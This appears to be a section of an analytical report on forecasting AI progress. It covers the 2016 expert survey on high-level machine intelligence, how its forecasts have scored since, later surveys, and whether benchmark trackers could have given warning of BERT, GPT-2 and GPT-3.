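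Timing was also a problem, because OpenAI worked from published papers and could add each point to its chart only after the result was public. Any advance warning had to come from extending the trend line. Data centre construction and chip orders can give earlier notice. Epoch AI now tracks the construction of AI data centres through satellite images and permits. The largest take about two years to build, so outsiders can see a large increase in computing power coming, though they still can't tell what anyone will train with it.

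In 2018 OpenAI could say only that more computation "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many fields. Sevilla and colleagues cite six works on the link between a model's scale and its abilities, and only one came out before the chart, a paper by Hestness and colleagues from December 2017. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the paper that measured this link for large language models in January 2020. A reader who waited for that paper would have had about four months' warning before GPT-3.

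## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Test scores and compute estimates describe finished work. Researchers also know about work in progress and ideas that have not yet produced a score, so their expectations might give earlier notice of an advance. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, partly to help policymakers prepare. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the main results.

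### The people and the questions

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely to answer than anyone else.

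Afterwards the team compared the people who replied with a random sample of 399 who had not, and called the differences small. That description is fair for region but less so for experience. Respondents averaged 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for nonrespondents. Neither difference looks like chance, but they probably had little effect on the forecasts, because neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a respondent expected powerful AI.

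Each respondent received a random subset of the questions. Some answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the automation of particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They then gave a date for the full automation of labour, the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

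Respondents also estimated when 32 "milestones", narrower tasks such as folding laundry or composing a hit song, would be feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw four milestones, so between 24 and 52 people judged each one.

### From three numbers to one date

Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability against time.

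Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, whose curve rises from zero towards 100% and is determined by two numbers, its shape and its scale. Then they averaged everyone's curves, year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, even if few individuals put the chance near 50% for that year. For example, if one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%.

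The choice of curve matters most for distant events. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI will never come. When asked for the chance of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years, the median respondent gave 0%, 0.01% and 3%. Those answers contain almost no information about when the chance reaches 50%, so the formula largely determines that date.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, later combined the same 2016 answers by taking the median shape and the median scale instead of averaging the curves. This moved the HLMI date only slightly, from 2061 to 2058, but it moved the date for writing a bestselling novel from 2049 to 2059 and the date for beating professional testers at every Atari game from 2025 to late 2033.

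### What researchers expected

On average, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. For full automation of labour, the figures were 20 and 122 years.

These two results contradict each other. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI, yet the respondents put it 77 years later. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The order of the questions may explain part of this gap. Respondents who had just thought about surgeons, and then about the hardest job to automate, would have had concrete obstacles in mind, whereas it is easy to agree that machines could do "every task" without thinking of specific obstacles.

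Respondents also disagreed sharply. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Yet according to AI Impacts, more than half of those asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher guessed "not much".

Some questions were about the recent past. Two-thirds of researchers said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only about a tenth said the opposite. The median career was six years long, so the speed-up they described was recent. AI Impacts also asked how much less progress the previous decade would have brought if hardware had become only 5 times cheaper instead of 20. The median answer was 50% less, the same as for halving the progress in algorithms, which suggests that researchers in 2016 already thought computing power mattered about as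 much as better algorithms. Halving the number of researchers would have reduced progress by only 30%, according to the median answer.

### When the wording changes the answer

The two ways of asking about time gave different results, though they should have agreed. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The results can be compared directly only because a typing error changed 50 years to 40 in the second question.

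The gap was wider for some of the milestones. Half the respondents put the chance of machines matching human telephone bankers within ten years at 90%, while the other half put it at 40%. For AI researchers' own jobs, one group gave a 50% chance within 50 years and the other gave 10%.

People tended to give later forecasts when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year it would reach a given probability, but less consistently than AI Impacts concluded. For 15 milestones, the median year for even odds was exactly ten years away, so the median probability at ten years should have been 50%. It was lower for seven of them, the same for five and higher for three, so no simple correction would remove the tendency.

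Differences in the definition of HLMI, on the other hand, seem to have affected the forecasts too little. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier to meet than the 2016 survey's definition. The 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. In early 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, put the same definition to 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. Their median dates were 2061 and 2065 respectively, as reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017).

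Walsh attributed much of the difference to who answered the earlier poll. Its largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who work on that goal may expect to reach it soon. This explains only part of the gap, since the poll's 29 highly cited AI researchers gave a date of 2050, which was also earlier than the date from Walsh's experts.

Grace and colleagues found Walsh's results reassuring. The median answer to their own most similar question was 2057, close to Walsh's 2061, and they called the two questions almost identical. But they had asked about machines that beat people at every task, while Walsh had asked about machines that match a typical person in most professions. Beating people at every task is harder and should come later, yet the forecast for it was four years earlier. Either the two groups of researchers held different views,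 or they skimmed the definition and answered a vaguer question about "human-level AI".

An indicator with a consistent error can still be useful, as a tide gauge that reads half a metre too high will still show the water rising. But the error in the HLMI date varies with the wording, the order of the questions, the mix of countries and the method of averaging. If a government had decided in 2016 to start preparing once researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI within 35 years, the respondents educated in Asia would already have met that threshold. Those educated in North America would not have met it for about 40 years, unless they changed their forecasts. If the government had used the question about occupations instead, it would have waited until the next century.

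The survey is therefore better suited to showing changes than to predicting a date, but it can show changes only if someone repeats it with the same questions, the same method and a similar sample.

### Scoring the first five and a half years

The forecast dates for some milestones soon passed, so those forecasts can be checked. Levermore (2023), in a post for AI Impacts, scored the answers of the respondents who had named years. He counted a task as feasible by the end of 2021 if somebody had publicly done it by February 2023, because the definition of feasible allowed for a year of work.

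He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The respondents' probabilities implied that about 9 would. He then calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times sooner.

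Levermore called this a fairly good job, with caveats. His verdicts were partly subjective, and changing just one can move the score noticeably. For example, he accepted that a machine could explain its moves in any game it plays well. If he had decided otherwise, the score would have improved to 0.19. He also rounded the probabilities down. If the median respondent gave a task a 10% chance at 3 years and 50% at 10 years, he counted it as 10% at five and a half years. He thought this was unfair to the experts, but drawing straight lines between their answers gives almost the same score, about 0.22.

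A more serious problem is that a much simpler forecast does just as well. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance, and that forecast also scores about 0.22. The experts were right about how many milestones would be met, but their views on which would come first added almost nothing to their score.

Levermore tested the experts' ranking by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones at random, and got a much worse score of 0.31. But he shuffled only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The ranking therefore held some information, though the experts lost most of the benefit by being too sure of it.

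Their mistakes also followed a pattern. Six tasks had been achieved that Levermore scored as 10% likely, including transcribing speech, writing simple programs and answering open-ended questions. Four that he scored as 50% likely had not: folding laundry, beating the best players at *StarCraft II* and at *Angry Birds*, and learning Atari games within 20 minutes of play. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. This is a bad combination for a warning system, because the total looked right while the most important field was running ahead of the forecast.

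Zhang and colleagues reached a lower count, finding that only two of the 2016 milestones had been achieved by January 2022, compared with the 3.92 forecast by their own method of averaging. The two were winning at poker and outperforming people at Atari. A year later, Levermore also counted the poker milestone as met but marked the Atari one as unmet, even though Atari performance is scored numerically.

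Miles Brundage, who had analysed AlphaGo's hardware, is a useful comparison because he made one-year forecasts and scored them himself. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reported a Brier score of 0.22 on 11 predictions, seven of them correct. Two of the seven, that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017 and that no human would beat AlphaGo, were what he called freebies. Without them, his score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time.

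Most of his successful predictions extrapolated past trends. He predicted that the best program's median score across the Atari games would end the year at 300–500% of a professional tester's, and it reached 434%. However, that program needed far more computation than its predecessors, and the best result with resources comparable to theirs was 223%. He was wrong when he relied on other people's optimism or interest. He expected speech recognition to be essentially solved because one expert was optimistic, and he expected an impressive result in transfer learning because the area was fashionable.

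These scores don't help much in judging the date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because someone can be right about next year's benchmarks and still be wrong about HLMI by decades. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's forecasts for milestones and their forecasts for HLMI. More recently, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups did about equally well.

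### The ten-year mark and the long forecasts

The 2016 respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, according to the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. Levermore's rule allows a year for a laboratory to do the work, so the forecasts can't be fully scored until mid-2027.

The framing effect makes it uncertain which forecast to compare with the outcome. The median chances that one half of the respondents gave for ten years add up to about 13 milestones. The other half's answers imply between 18 and 19 over the same period. If the final count is 16, one group predicted too few milestones and the other too many, although the sample was split at random.

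The count has certainly risen since 2023. Levermore still marked the high-school history essay as unmet, and few teachers would agree with him now. The clearest changes are in mathematics, where respondents had expected a very long wait:

| Forecast | Median year for even odds, from respondents who named years | Year from the averaged curves |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2050 |
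| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2059 |
| Do the job of an AI researcher | 2066 | 2096 (educated in Europe), 2125 (Asia), 2140 (North America) |

The Putnam is an undergraduate contest with very hard problems that have known solutions. Proving publishable theorems is harder because nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

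The manuscripts do not settle whether the theorem milestone has been met, because it requires a system to choose its own theorems and to do this routinely, and journals still need time to referee the work. But if even a small share of the papers hold up, machines have come close to the milestone about 30 to 40 years before the median dates. A system that can do such work should also be able to solve Putnam problems, so the Putnam milestone has very probably been met about 25 years early. These are the largest errors in the survey that can be checked so far, and they suggest that the experts were much too cautious. They hardly affected Levermore's scoring, because in 2023 a low probability was still correct for both tasks.

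Experts remain divided about what AI will achieve in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI will by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

The forecast for AI researchers is the most important for early warning, because machines that did this job could speed up all the others. It is also the hardest to score, because a program can do much of a researcher's work without being able to replace the researcher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points to systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can propose and test changes to itself without a person stepping in each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the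 evidence on automated research as mixed, noting that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether an idea worked. Nobody has shown that machines can do the whole job, but a date between 2096 and 2140 now looks far too late.

### How the date moved

Later surveys asked similar questions, which makes it possible to see when researchers changed their minds:

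| Survey | Respondents behind the forecast | What machines must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | Every task | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | 289 authors from the same two conferences | More than 90% of paid tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every task | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading AI venues | Every task | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | Every task | 2042 |

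Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey, and AI Impacts ran the others. The 2019 definition requires machines to do 90% of tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier target than the 2016 one, so an unchanged date may mean that researchers had become slightly more cautious. The best evidence comes from 49 people who answered the original question in both years. Their date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be chance.

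*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date moved 12 years earlier. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to the earlier ones, so the wording cannot explain the change. The sample did change, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey as the largest of its kind. But Walsh surveyed people from broader AI conferences in 2017 and got a date much like the one from machine-learning researchers, which suggests that adding other kinds of AI researcher does not by itself make the date a decade earlier. A different mix of countries might have that effect.

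OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had barely changed after Google released BERT in 2018 and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It moved only after people inside and outside the field had tried a capable language model for themselves, which was too late to give warning of such models.

The forecasts for narrower tasks did better. In the 2019 survey, researchers expected 13 of the 18 repeated milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016. The forecast date for a bestselling novel became about 25 years earlier, moving to 2034, and the date for the Putnam competition became 29 years earlier. Almost all the answers came in before GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that language models such as BERT might explain the new optimism about novels. The shift is more striking because the 2019 survey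 asked when somebody would have publicly achieved each task, which should come later than when the task becomes feasible, as the 2016 survey had asked.

The 2019 survey gave a signal in the right field and the right direction, but it was weak. About 37 people judged each milestone, and whether the differences between the two surveys were statistically significant depended on the test. Zhang and colleagues didn't publish the results until June 2022, two years after GPT-3. The predicted dates were also still too late. In 2019 researchers expected a program to beat people at Atari by 2024, nine years sooner than the 2016 respondents had, and DeepMind announced one within six months.

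Müller and Bostrom had warned that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when people are asked. A predicted date that moves back a year every year is useless as an indicator. The recent surveys have broken this pattern. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. The new date, 2042, is close to the 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's poll and the 2039 that readers of the news website The Conversation gave Walsh in 2017, though both used the easier definition. Walsh worried at the time that public expectations were running ahead of the experts'.

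The answers to the two main questions remain inconsistent. In December 2024 the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large.

Slow publication and poor coverage have become bigger problems for the survey than the wording of its questions. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them, and the field had changed by then. Only 10% of the people invited replied. The survey also draws its sample from papers at venues where the leading AI companies now publish less, so their researchers are probably under-represented.

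More recent polls suggest that opinion has kept moving, but they are weak evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews, an online publication, ran in early October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than HLMI.

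Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed staff at Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory. More than half thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. People like Anthropic's staff are the most likely to have early knowledge of the next advance, but they were also describing their employer's product in a survey that their employer published.

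## What the measures showed of the language models of 2018 to 2020

AI researchers brought their forecast dates for human-level machines much closer only after they had used ChatGPT. Benchmark scores should have given earlier notice, because the papers that introduced the first large language models reported many of them. Google's BERT (October 2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) and GPT-3 (May 2020) are good test cases. The EFF notebook already contained several of the benchmarks on which these models set records, so anyone who kept it up to date could have followed their progress.

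### Three ways to give a model a task

All three models learned from large amounts of ordinary text before anyone gave them a particular task. They differ in what the user has to do next.

BERT needs further training for each task. A researcher adds one layer to the network, then trains the network on examples of the task, such as questions with their answers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported new records on eleven language tasks this way, using almost the same network each time.

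GPT-2 can attempt a task without further training. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that a model picks up tasks while learning to predict text, because the web is full of demonstrations. For example, an article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, so learning some French helps a model predict the next words. The researchers trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well.

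With GPT-3, the user can also put examples of the task in the prompt, which is the text the model continues. Someone might type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would add its translation. The model's parameters don't change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot learning, depending on whether the prompt has no examples, one or a few.

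### New scores on the notebook's tests

LAMBADA tests whether a program can follow a story well enough to guess the last word of a passage. In Eckersley and Nasser's example, a man tries to smile without losing his cigarette, a woman tells him where the shutter is, and the program must guess that he takes the "camera".

Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, tests how well a program predicts each word from the words before it. The score is called perplexity:

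perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the program gave to the actual next word. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 36 means that the program was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely words.

The table adds two more of the notebook's tests. In the Children's Book Test, a program chooses which of ten words is missing from a story. The Hutter Prize text is the sample of Wikipedia that the notebook used to measure compression.

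| Test | Notebook, autumn 2017 | Best before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | Marked unsolved | 59.2% | 63.2% | 76.2% zero-shot, 86.4% few-shot |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | No target | 46.5 | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 71.9%, unsolved | 85.7% | 93.3% | No score |
| Hutter Prize text, bits per character | 1.27, solved | 0.99 | 0.93 | No score |

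GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight language-modelling datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, without training on the datasets' own data. The exception was a dataset whose sentences were in shuffled order, which leaves little context for a model to use.

The notebook would have misled its readers about two of these tests. It gave 71.9% as the best score for common nouns in the Children's Book Test, about 14 points too low, because nobody had entered the 85.7% that another group published in 2016. It also listed the Hutter Prize text as solved, but programs kept improving on it afterward. A reader who took "solved" literally would have stopped following a series that could still show progress.

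LAMBADA's scores need more care. GPT-2's first result was only 52.7%, because it often chose words that could continue the sentence but not end it. A filter that removed very common words raised the score to 63.2%. The previous record came from a program that could only pick words from the passage. Since 19% of the answers do not appear there, such a program could never have scored above 81%. (Eckersley and Nasser describe the answer as a word that hasn't appeared, which is true of that 19% only.)

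GPT-3's score has another weakness. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that GPT-3's developers estimated that 57% of the LAMBADA test examples were in its training data, and suggests that this may be part of the reason GPT-3 did so much better than the paper's own models. The overlap makes the score a poor measure of how far the technology had advanced in a year, though not a worthless one, since a model may have seen a passage without memorising its last word.

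Even at face value, GPT-3's LAMBADA score would not have counted as a discontinuity. The previous record was 68.0%, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, so accuracy had risen by four or five points in the year or so since GPT-2. At that rate, GPT-3's zero-shot gain of 8 points was about two years of progress and its few-shot gain of 18 points about four, both well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had even suggested that larger language models were bringing diminishing returns on LAMBADA.

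### A speed-up that depends on the units

SQuAD, the test with questions about Wikipedia passages, has the best continuous record. The notebook covers it up to September 2017, Devlin and colleagues give BERT's score for October 2018, and the AI Index has one for May 2019. There are two ways to work out the speed of progress from these scores:

| Date | Best score | Gain since the previous row, per year | Fall in error since the previous row, per year |
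|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 80.4 | | |
| September 2017 | 85.9 | 6.3 points | 32% |
| October 2018 | 93.2 | 6.9 points | 50% |
| May 2019 | 95 | About 3 points | About 40% |

Progress measured in points hardly changed when BERT arrived and then slowed by more than half. Progress measured by the remaining error (100 minus the score) sped up considerably and stayed faster than before. The second measure is better for a test with a maximum score, since the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. But someone had to choose to use it, and the notebook and the Index both plotted plain scores.

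The jump was easier to see on harder tests. BERT raised the record by 5.1 points to 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions without an answer, and by 7.7 points to 80.5 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks.

Scores on school science exams rose even more. In 2017 the Allen Institute's program, Aristo, got 57.9% on middle-school questions without diagrams. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that by September 2019 Aristo scored over 90% on the New York Regents exam for eighth grade and over 83% on the one for twelfth grade. The institute had worked on the problem since 2014, and the paper attributes part of the improvement to recent language models.

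These scores come from different exams. The middle-school questions of 2017 came from several states, and the notebook's separate New York series was for fourth grade. The new results also leave out questions with diagrams. Aristo got only 34.3% of those right in 2017, when guessing among four answers would have given 25%. Still, a rise of about 32 points in two years on roughly similar questions is far too large for the choice of exam to explain. Eckersley and Nasser had written that merely looking up information was not enough to pass such exams, so this result should have caught the attention of anyone still using their list.

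### Who was still keeping the records

By 2019 the notebook had been inactive for more than a year. SQuAD and GLUE had their own public rankings, as did the Allen Institute's science questions, and the website Papers with Code collected scores from many fields. The 2019 edition of the AI Index drew on all of these sources.

Of the projects described so far, only the Index was still publishing benchmark results every year, and its language tests were well chosen to show how fast the field was moving. But it missed GPT-2's most striking results because it did not follow LAMBADA, Penn Treebank or the Children's Book Test. The notebook included those tests but had no new scores.

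The 2019 edition, which included Sam Bowman's remarks on how fast programs were mastering new tests, came out that December, five months before GPT-3. The next edition came out in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3. It correctly reported that progress in language was starting to outpace the benchmarks used to test it, but by then this had already happened.

The Penn Treebank results were scattered across individual papers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on this test and a similar one, WikiText. It found that the computation needed to reach a given score had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

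At that average rate, a model in mid-2020 would need about 1/23 of the computation needed for the same score in mid-2017. The interval runs from 1/6 to about 1/150. Language models therefore improved through better methods as well as larger training runs. Much of the evidence was public by 2019, but nobody at the AI Index or EFF had combined it.

The AI Index tracked the cost of training a program to a fixed score of 75 on SQuAD, which fell from $8 to 57 cents by December 2018. Such a cost can keep falling after the best scores have reached their ceiling, so this kind of measure stays useful for longer. But 75 was already below the record in 2016, so the measure showed how cheaply people could repeat an old result, not what the newest models could do.

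### A better signal inside the GPT-2 paper

The most useful warning of GPT-3 was probably a table in the paper on its predecessor. OpenAI had trained four versions of the model in different sizes, and Radford and colleagues gave scores for each:

| Parameters | LAMBADA, accuracy | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 40.3 |
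| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 35.8 |

GPT-2's scores improved steadily with size. Between its two largest versions, a doubling in size added about 3 points on LAMBADA and cut perplexity on Penn Treebank by 11%. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly seven doublings from the largest GPT-2. If each doubling had brought the same improvement, GPT-3 would have scored about 84% on LAMBADA, with a perplexity of 16 on Penn Treebank. Its zero-shot results were 76% on LAMBADA and a perplexity of 20.5.

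This rough forecast is too optimistic, which a careful reader might have expected because the gains were already shrinking. Each doubling had added about 6 points on LAMBADA between the two smallest versions, then 4, then 3. But the forecast is close enough to have been useful, and someone could have made it 15 months before GPT-3 appeared and 11 months before OpenAI published its proper study of how scores depend on size.

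A forecaster would also have needed to guess that OpenAI would build a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which no one could have inferred from a benchmark. The trackers were not designed to record scores by model size, either. Eckersley and Nasser's instructions to contributors prioritized scores at or near the record. A contributor who followed them would probably have entered GPT-2's 63.2% and left out the three smaller versions, so the entry would not have shown how the score changed with size.

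### Learning from examples in the prompt

A reader could therefore have predicted better scores on language tests. It would have been much harder to predict that people would use GPT-3 by describing a new task in the prompt, with a few examples, and having the model do it.

Eckersley and Nasser had thought of something close to this. Their notebook lists "one shot learning", which they describe as taking in important truths from a single example, but gives no metric for it. They usually framed a metric as whether software could learn to do X "given training data of type Y", which implied separate training for each task. That form fitted GPT-3 poorly, because GPT-3 needed no training data for a new task beyond what fitted in the prompt.

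The closest thing to a measurement was Omniglot, which tests learning new concepts from very few examples, but it was misleading. Neural networks had improved at recognising a handwritten character after seeing it once. But the AI Index reported in 2019 that on the original version of this task they were still behind Bayesian program learning, an older method that models how people draw characters. A few months before GPT-3, someone relying on Omniglot would have predicted that other programs would learn from few examples better than neural networks.

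GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA was 76.2% with no examples in the prompt and 72.5% with one. Several examples raised it to 86.4% by showing that the answer had to be exactly one word. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% without examples and 41.5% with them.

GPT-3 was the same model with or without examples in its prompt, so anyone who tested it on WebQuestions without examples would have missed most of what it could do. In a warning system, the test procedure would have caused this miss, and checking the scores afterwards would not have revealed it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also reports that few-shot performance improves strongly with a model's size, so a tester who found this method weak on small models could have been badly wrong about large ones.

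### One model for many tasks

GPT-2's score on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages of text, shows why record scores are a poor guide to general ability. GPT-2 scored 55, far below the best programs, so a chart of the best scores would have left it out. But it matched or beat three of the four comparison systems without using any of the roughly 127,000 training examples those systems had learned from.

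The same was true of GPT-3 on several well-known tests:

| Test | Best earlier score | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choose the right ending for a story) | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| HellaSwag (choose the most sensible continuation) | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| SuperGLUE (a harder successor to GLUE) | 88.9, in 2019 | 71.8 |

Programs trained specifically for each of these tests did better than GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, the newest language benchmark in the Index's 2019 edition, GPT-3 scored 17 points lower than a model from the year before. A government official who watched only the SuperGLUE record would have concluded that nothing important happened in May 2020.

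GPT-3 was important because one model did fairly well on all these tests with hardly any preparation. Measuring this requires a table with a row for each system and a column for each test, which shows how many tasks a single system can handle. The notebook and the Index instead listed the record scores for each test, and each record could belong to a different program.

Suitable tests had begun to appear. Radford and colleagues mention GLUE and decaNLP, a 2018 set of ten tasks for a single model. GLUE's overall score for each system is a step in the right direction, but GLUE allows separate training for each of its nine tasks, so a high score shows that a model is easy to adapt, not that it can do a new task without further training. The notebook's own all-or-nothing test of generality would also have failed to distinguish GPT-3 from a chess program. GPT-3 could not play Atari games, so both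 would have failed the test.

### Writing usable code

Writing code is the clearest case of an ability that people discovered by using a model. In the summer of 2020, people with early access to GPT-3 posted demonstrations in which it turned plain descriptions into working code for simple web pages. No good measure of this ability existed at the time. The notebook's card-game benchmark tested a much narrower ability, writing correct code for *Hearthstone* cards after training on hundreds of them.

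In July 2021, OpenAI published HumanEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model's code works by running it on test cases. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, while Codex, a related model with extra training on code, solved 28.8%. The 2020 demonstrations of GPT-3 writing code had therefore made it look more capable than it was, but they correctly suggested that language models would soon be able to write some working code.

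Nobody could have used HumanEval as a warning of GPT-3's coding ability, because it appeared 14 months after the model. Designing a test for an ability is much easier once a program has some of that ability. Before that, a researcher has to guess which abilities will matter, and all the scores will be close to zero.

### How long a change takes to notice

Even a good measure takes time to show that progress has sped up, and part of the delay comes before results are published. The web pages in GPT-2's training data had all been linked by December 2017, but its paper came out in February 2019. OpenAI may have spent much of that time training and testing the model, and outsiders who relied on published results could not see that work.

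After publication, readers need enough results to tell a lasting change from a chance fluctuation. As a made-up example, suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 8 points a year and speeds up to 15. Readings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. A careful analyst knows the old trend and raises the alarm when a reading is two standard deviations, or 6 points, above it.

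The gap between the new trend and the old one grows by 15 − 8 = 7 points a year. The typical reading therefore reaches the alarm level after:

(2 × 3) ÷ (15 − 8) = 0.86 years, or about 10 months

If the index appears in a yearly report, readers may wait up to 12 more months, for a total of up to 22. A monthly report would avoid most of that extra wait, but not the first 10 months.

If the analyst lowered the alarm level to one standard deviation, the delay would drop to about 5 months. But if the scatter follows a normal distribution, about one reading in six would set off the alarm without any change in the trend. With monthly readings, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 87%, compared with 24% at two standard deviations. The best remedy is to reduce the scatter, for example by averaging more tests, because halving it would halve the delay without adding false alarms.

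These numbers are close to a real case. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the organisation's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. After April 2024, the best score grew by around 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, so the earlier rate must have been about 8 points a year. The analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the speed-up began.

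Someone could have looked sooner, so 20 months was not necessarily the shortest possible delay. The starting date is also uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. But even a research institute that specialises in such data described the change well after it had happened. Similarly, with the language models of 2018, Bowman's comment on the unusual speed of progress came out 14 months after BERT.

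A speed-up lasting several years would still be visible in time to be useful. The delay matters more when a single new model brings the change people most need to know about. An analyst using the yearly report in the illustration might have had no confirmed alarm in the 19 months between BERT and GPT-3.

### Newer measures reach their limits too

Researchers have since built measures that avoid some of these problems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This puts very different models on one scale that, unlike a percentage, has no natural maximum.

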